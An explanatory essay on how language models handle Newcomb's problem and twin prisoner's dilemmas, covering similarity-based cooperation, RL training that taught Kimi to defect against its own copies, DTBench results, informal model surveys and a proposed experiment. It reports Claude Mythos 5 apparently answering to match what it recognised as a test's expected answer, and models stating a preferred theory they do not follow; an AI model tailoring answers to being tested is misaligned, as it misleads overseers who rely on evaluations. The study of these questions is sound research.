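If a model can be fooled about similarity, it matters how much error is compatible with cooperation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies this using two principals, such as developers, who each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are, plus random noise. This setup avoids much of the dispute between decision theories, because a principal's choice of policy causally affects the number the other policy receives. A CDT principal can therefore have a reason to submit a cooperative policy.

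In the simplest example, each policy receives a number equal to the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus some noise, and it cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. The noise is equally likely to take any value between 0 and e. If both principals set the threshold at e, both policies always cooperate. Now suppose one principal lowers her threshold by a small amount d.

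1. The gap is now d, so the other policy cooperates only if the noise is at most e − d. Its probability of cooperating falls by d/e.
2. Her own policy also sees a gap of d and has a threshold lower by d, so it cooperates only if the noise is at most e − 2d. Its probability of cooperating falls by 2d/e.
3. She saves one point for each cooperation she withholds and loses two for each one she no longer receives. The gain of 2d/e exactly cancels the loss of 2 × d/e.

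At the Kimi payoffs, the benefit is exactly two points, so she neither gains nor loses by changing. She would lose by changing if the benefit were larger and gain if it were smaller. The amount of noise doesn't affect this, because e cancels. If the noise doubles, the principals can double their thresholds and cooperate as before.

The outcome depends heavily on the shape of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, a very large error is always possible, so no finite threshold guarantees cooperation. At these payoffs, the principals can sustain only thresholds at or below the most likely value of the noise. Even if the noise is tiny, each policy then cooperates at most half the time, and each principal expects at most half a point instead of one.

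Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way in a more complicated version of the dilemma. Networks that only learned to respond to each other ended up at or near mutual defection in all 26 runs. In 28 other runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, and 26 of those runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff was a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage of training, but much less once they began adapting to each other.

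### Programs that read each other's code

Earlier work on "program equilibrium" let each program read the other's code in full. The simplest cooperative program, which several researchers described between 1984 and 2004, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both principals submit it, neither gains by switching to a different program. But it defects even against a copy that differs only by a blank line.

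A more tolerant program needs to test whether the other program is like itself, and the test will make mistakes. Suppose it recognises a copy with probability a and mistakes a program that always defects for a copy with probability b. A principal who submits a copy expects 2a − a, or a points, and one who submits the defector expects 2b. Submitting the copy is therefore better when a is more than twice b. If the test is equally accurate for copies and defectors, it must be right more than two thirds of the time. This threshold is lower than the 0.75 above because a program that fails to recognise its copy also keeps its own point. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker needs the same accuracy when rescue is worth twice the price.

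A program can also look for a proof of what the other program will do, which works even when their code differs. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a recent program that searches for reasons to cooperate and reasons to defect at the same time. It cooperates if it can prove that a proof of the other's cooperation exists. It defects if it can prove that a proof of the other's defection comes before any proof of its own. It cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against a program that always defects, but it also cooperates with one that always cooperates, even though defecting would give it a higher payoff.

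Löb's theorem keeps two such copies from waiting for each other forever. It states that a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can prove the statement itself. The post's author found the two conditions by brute-force search and has no independent rationale for them. The method also requires each program to have the other's exact code, so it gives no accuracy threshold for an agent that has only an approximate copy.

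### What agents learn from playing against predictors

Developers rarely write an agent's rule for such games by hand. More often the agent learns from rewards, which can teach it to defect against its copies. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, any policy it settles on must be "ratifiable". A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent is following that policy.

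In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's probability p of one-boxing and fills the opaque box with that probability. One-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. As the learner discovers this, it two-boxes more often, and the predictor fills the opaque box less often. The only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which earns 5, while always one-boxing would earn 10. A learner that stopped exploring early might keep one-boxing because it never learned what two-boxing earns.

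The result is different if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed hit rate. One-boxing then earns more in the learner's own experience whenever R exceeds 0.75, and it learns to one-box. Many real predictors may be somewhere in between. Suppose the forecast matches the agent's actual draw with probability h, perhaps because the developer reuses the same random numbers, and otherwise comes from a separate draw from the same policy. One-boxing earns more during training only when

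h > K/M

If an agent one-boxes 99% of the time, the forecast is right in 98% of rounds even when h is zero, yet the agent gradually learns to take both boxes. Reusing random numbers in a single test can change what the agent learns, even though it doesn't change the agent's best choice.

A policy is ratifiable against a copy exactly when the two players' policies form a Nash equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Bell and colleagues left open whether the same holds for policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of an agent's actions and are common in training language models.

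The Kimi experiment used such a method. Researchers gave the model 32 short scenarios in which it faced another instance of itself, and sampled 16 responses to each scenario at each training step. They scored each response by its average points against the other 15, then reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If 90% of a large group cooperates, a cooperator averages 0.8 points and a defector 1.8, while the group averages 0.9. Training therefore favours defection, even though the group's average falls towards zero as defection spreads.

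After 70 steps of training, Kimi's stated views had changed as well as its play. Asked 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Before training, it never called cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational in 20 attempts, but afterwards it did so in 18 of 20.

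Every scenario in this experiment involved another player with the same weights, so the degree of similarity did not vary. The experiment shows that training can change how much a model's choice depends on similarity it recognises. In one response from the end of training, Kimi wrote that the other player was the same model and would reason identically, then defected because defection was the dominant choice. Before this training, Kimi cooperated reliably at high scores in Kundu and colleagues' study.

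The researchers built the games to produce the effect easily, and they have no estimate of its size in ordinary training, where few tasks look so much like a textbook dilemma. In the scenarios with a 10-point temptation, copies that randomize independently do best by defecting 44% of the time, so some of the defection that training reinforced was not a mistake even by FDT's standard.

One possible remedy is to train a model to choose the policy it would want every instance in its position to follow. At the two-point temptation it would then always cooperate, so training would have no defections to reinforce. But at a four-point temptation, the best shared policy is to cooperate 75% of the time. A model that cannot randomise reliably would need an outside source of random numbers to follow that policy. Without one, training could again push it towards always defecting.

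## What language models choose in Newcomb's problem

Kimi K2.6 learned to defect against its copies after 70 steps of training. Without such training, most language models lean toward cooperating with their copies, and nearly all of those asked say they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. EDT, FDT and UDT all recommend one-boxing against an accurate predictor, so this answer doesn't show which theory a model follows, if any. It also doesn't show whether the model would change its answer if the predictor were less accurate.

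### A question set for decision theory

In December 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. The current version, DTBench, has 537 questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test whether a model understands the theories, for example by asking what CDT would recommend in a given case. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, and each answer may agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither.

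In the 2024 study, models that understood the theories better leaned more towards EDT, and so towards one-boxing. The researchers used groups of questions about a single scenario to test whether all models favour EDT equally and the stronger ones are just better at working out which answer goes with it. Even after they allowed for how well a model understood the scenario, its general skill at decision theory predicted how far it would side with EDT.

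*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 correctly answers 98% of the 407 questions about what the theories recommend, whereas random guessing would get 40%. In a 2026 comparison, the correlation between understanding the theories and rejecting CDT's answers was 0.8 across all developers, 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's. Among Anthropic's leading models, release date predicted rejection of CDT just as well as understanding did. Anthropic changed many other things from one model to the next, so greater understanding may not be the cause.

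### Two informal surveys

*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports how nine models from seven developers answered the question "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" in June 2025, with web search turned off. All nine chose one box, although Mistral Small did so only after a second message told it to pick. The question didn't specify the predictor's accuracy, and several models supplied their own. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, assumed the predictor was more than 99% reliable.

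Philosophers are much more divided than the models. In a 2020 survey, 31% of philosophers favoured one box and 39% favoured two; among specialists in decision theory, 20% favoured one and 73% favoured two. But in a 2013 survey of LessWrong, an online forum where FDT is popular, 63% of users favoured one box and 7% favoured two. The models may have learned their answer from text like the forum's. A reader of *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", as LessWrong users do and most philosophers don't. None of the models mentioned FDT.

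A follow-up in early 2026 put the problem to seven newer models, four American (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three Chinese (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). All seven took one box. The models were then asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could hold only $1,001, which raises the predictor accuracy needed for one-boxing from 0.5005 to about 0.9995. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, Gemini became much less confident, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer.

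DeepSeek and Grok both calculated that, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is about $991 for taking one box and $1,010 for taking both. DeepSeek therefore took both boxes, but Grok still took one. On those figures CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT all recommend two boxes, so Grok's answer fits none of them, although the follow-up describes Grok as the more principled of the two for giving it. Claude argued that one-boxing is still better because it pays $1,001 instead of $1,000, which is correct only if the predictor is almost never wrong.

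The same models also considered the smoking lesion problem. Qwen declined again, and the other six said they would smoke, though Kimi had little confidence in its answer. One-boxing and smoking is the combination that Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT to recommend. An EDT agent would also choose it if it had already learned about the lesion from its craving. The models could also have learned both answers from discussions of FDT, since these are two of the best-known problems in the field. The follow-up relied on a few conversations with each model, and its author warned that the wording may have influenced the answers.

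### Claude Opus 4.7 and the confounded questions

Anthropic used the Oesterheld questions to test Claude Opus 4.7 and again found that models with a better understanding of decision theory favored EDT more. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's system card, argues that the trend is towards a different pattern of choices, which the test measures badly because it was built to separate EDT from CDT. The commentary hints that this pattern is FDT's, and adds that Opus 4.7 says it doesn't endorse EDT when asked directly.

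Two of the question set's creators replied in the comments, and one of them sorted the questions on which Opus 4.7's answers did not fully agree with EDT.

| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| EDT and FDT recommend the same answer | 13 |
| EDT and FDT differ because FDT disregards an observation | 2 |
| The question refers to EDT by name | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |
| Confounded | 16 |

A question is confounded if the answer may depend on something other than the model's preference between theories. In one example, an AI assistant helping Alice program an AI agent notices that her program will make the agent behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT recommends, and the model must say whether the assistant is obliged to warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as agreeing with CDT. But a model that prefers EDT might also answer "no" if it thought the matter too minor to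 mention. Other confounded questions are about whether an argument for one of the theories is sound, and a model can reject a bad argument for a theory it accepts.

Another question in the set has a similar weakness. The model is told that LessWrong users usually endorse one-boxing, then asked which theory it favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Kimi K2.6 chose CDT in 118 of 997 attempts before its extra training. In just over half of those 118, its reasoning included hostile remarks about the forum, so its answer partly reflects its attitude to LessWrong.

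The breakdown doesn't support the commentary's suggestion very well. Opus 4.7 departed from EDT on 17 of the unconfounded questions, and FDT's disregard for observations could explain only two of these departures. On 13 of the other 15, the model departed from FDT as well. One of those 13 was a disguised smoking lesion problem, in which Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking.

### What Claude Mythos 5 did when it considered FDT

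Anthropic looked more closely at FDT in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. At the highest effort setting, Mythos 5 mentioned FDT in most of its answers to the questions about its own view. In 102 answers it worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of these it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose the answer they both recommended. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose their answer in 10. Its choices therefore matched FDT in 100 of the 102 answers, EDT in 92 and CDT in 10.

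This is better evidence of a preference for FDT than one-boxing is, because FDT and EDT recommend different choices in the 12 disagreements. But no expert checked whether the model was right about what FDT recommends, and the count excludes every answer in which the model didn't mention FDT.

The model may also have been trying to give the answer it thought was expected. In an excerpt that Anthropic published, Mythos 5 refused to pay in the XOR blackmail problem. It recognised the problem, attributed it to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper, recalled that the paper argues for refusing, and noted that the expected answer was "no". The sums in the question, $100 million and $150 million, match Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 version. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice.

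Models can also say they prefer a theory without following it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 attempts when asked which decision theory they preferred. Yet in another informal test, a Claude Fable model took both boxes under the default prompt and took one only when the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think.

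### Cases that separate the theories

The table shows what each theory recommends in five cases, assuming any predictor is reliable. UDT's recommendations match FDT's in all five if it uses logical counterfactuals. If it conditions on its own output instead, they may match EDT's in the smoking lesion case and the case where the predictor uses statistics.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
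| Newcomb's problem | takes both | takes one | takes one |
| Smoking lesion | smokes | abstains, unless its craving has already told it about the lesion | smokes |
| Transparent boxes, both full | takes both | takes both | takes one |
| Predictor that uses only group statistics | takes both | takes one | takes both |
| XOR blackmail | refuses | pays | refuses |

A model that had memorised the literature could give FDT's answer in most of these cases without reasoning as FDT does. The predictor that uses statistics is probably the best test, because fewer people have written about it. But if the agent knows which group it belongs to, EDT will recommend two boxes too. Language models often know who built them, so an experimenter should group them by something they can't identify, such as which of two training runs produced them.

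DTBench has only a few questions on which EDT and FDT differ. Its creators tentatively plan to add more that separate EDT from updateless theories. One of them reports knowing of no case where FDT clearly differs from a version of EDT that disregards observations. Even a complete record of a model's choices might not show which of these two theories it follows.

### A test of the accuracy threshold

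No published study seems to have varied the stated accuracy of Newcomb's predictor and found that models switch near 0.5005. The closest is the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Kundu and colleagues, in which most models began to cooperate fully at similarity scores between 60% and 80%. The $1,001 question changed the threshold but didn't state the predictor's accuracy, so each model had to guess it.

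At the usual stakes, the threshold for taking one box is an accuracy of 0.5005, barely above chance. A model that calculates this threshold exactly and one that takes one box whenever the predictor beats a coin toss would choose differently only at accuracies between 0.5 and 0.5005. An experimenter should therefore vary the stakes along with the accuracy. The table shows what EDT recommends, and what FDT recommends if the predictor reads the agent's code.

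| Opaque prize as a multiple of the visible one | Threshold | R = 0.50 | R = 0.52 | R = 0.65 | R = 0.80 | R = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | both | one | one | one | one |
| 10 | 0.55 | both | both | one | one | one |
| 2 | 0.75 | both | both | both | one | one |
| 1.25 | 0.90 | both | both | both | both | one |

A model that follows CDT would take both boxes in all 20 combinations, while one that repeats the popular answer would take one box in all of them. A model that follows Nozick's instinct, taking one box only when the predictor is nearly certain to be right, would switch at the same accuracy in every row. With 100 answers for each combination, the standard error of each one-boxing rate would be at most five percentage points.

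To separate EDT from FDT, the experimenter could repeat the test with a predictor that bases its prediction only on which training run produced the model. An EDT model would make the same choices as before, while an FDT model would always take both boxes. In both versions, the experimenter should tell the model that the predictor is equally accurate for either choice, and should leave out Newcomb's name and the usual sums of money.

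Hypothetical answers may not match what a model would do for a real prize, as earlier tests of models' promises suggest. Neal's imagined predictor avoids the same problem with people by lying to an initial sample about its accuracy. An experimenter can avoid it with a language model without lying. She runs the model once with fixed random numbers and records its choice. With probability R, she sets the box to match that choice (full for one-boxing, empty for two-boxing), and otherwise she does the opposite. She then runs the model again with the same input and random numbers. The second choice will be the same as the first, so the prediction is correct with probability R whether the model takes one box or two, as the prompt states. One drawback is that a CDT model that knew about the first run might take one box because it could be in that run, where its choice affects whether the box is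 filled.

### When every model gives the same answer

All 16 answers in the two surveys were to take one box. A predictor that forecast "one-box" for every model without examining any of them would have matched every answer. But a constant forecast has zero discrimination and a q of zero, so an FDT model that knew how the predictor worked would take both boxes. If every model reasoned this way and acted on it, the predictor's hit rate would fall from 100% to zero.

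When nearly all models one-box, a good predictor can have a lower hit rate than a constant guess. Suppose 98% of models take one box. Always guessing that a model will one-box is right 98% of the time. A predictor that examines each model and fills the box for 95% of the one-boxers and 5% of the two-boxers is right only 95% of the time. Its discrimination is 0.9, which gives an EDT model a strong reason to take one box. But if only the hit rate mattered, the predictor would do better to stop examining models and always predict one-boxing once more than 95% of them one-box.

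A record of forecasts also contains little evidence about b when few models take both boxes. Among 1,000 models, the 2% that two-box are only 20 models. If the box was full for all 20, b could still be as low as 0.86 at 95% confidence. The discrimination could then be as high as 0.14, or 140 times what EDT requires at the usual stakes, even though the rival might seem to be guessing. If no model took both boxes, the record would contain no evidence about b.

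FDT's verdict depends on why the rival always forecasts "one-box". Suppose it asked the nine models in the 2025 survey and now forecasts whatever most of them said. If one model with its own procedure had answered "two-box" instead, the majority would still have been eight to one and the forecast would be the same. But if a single procedure had produced at least five of the nine answers, a different output from it would have reversed the forecast. Models could share a procedure if developers had trained them on one another's outputs. Identical answers don't prove that they do, because models can reach one-boxing by following EDT, by following FDT or by repeating what they have read.

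Another rival might have tested the model that now faces the boxes, under the same conditions. It also forecasts "one-box" and is right every time, but if the model's procedure had returned "two-box", the test would have shown this and the box would be empty, so q is close to 1. The two rivals have identical records, yet an FDT model should take both boxes against the one that always guesses and one box against the one that tested it.

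Training some versions of the model to take both boxes would distinguish the two predictors. The one that always predicts one-boxing would still fill the opaque box for those versions, while the one that tests each model would leave it empty.
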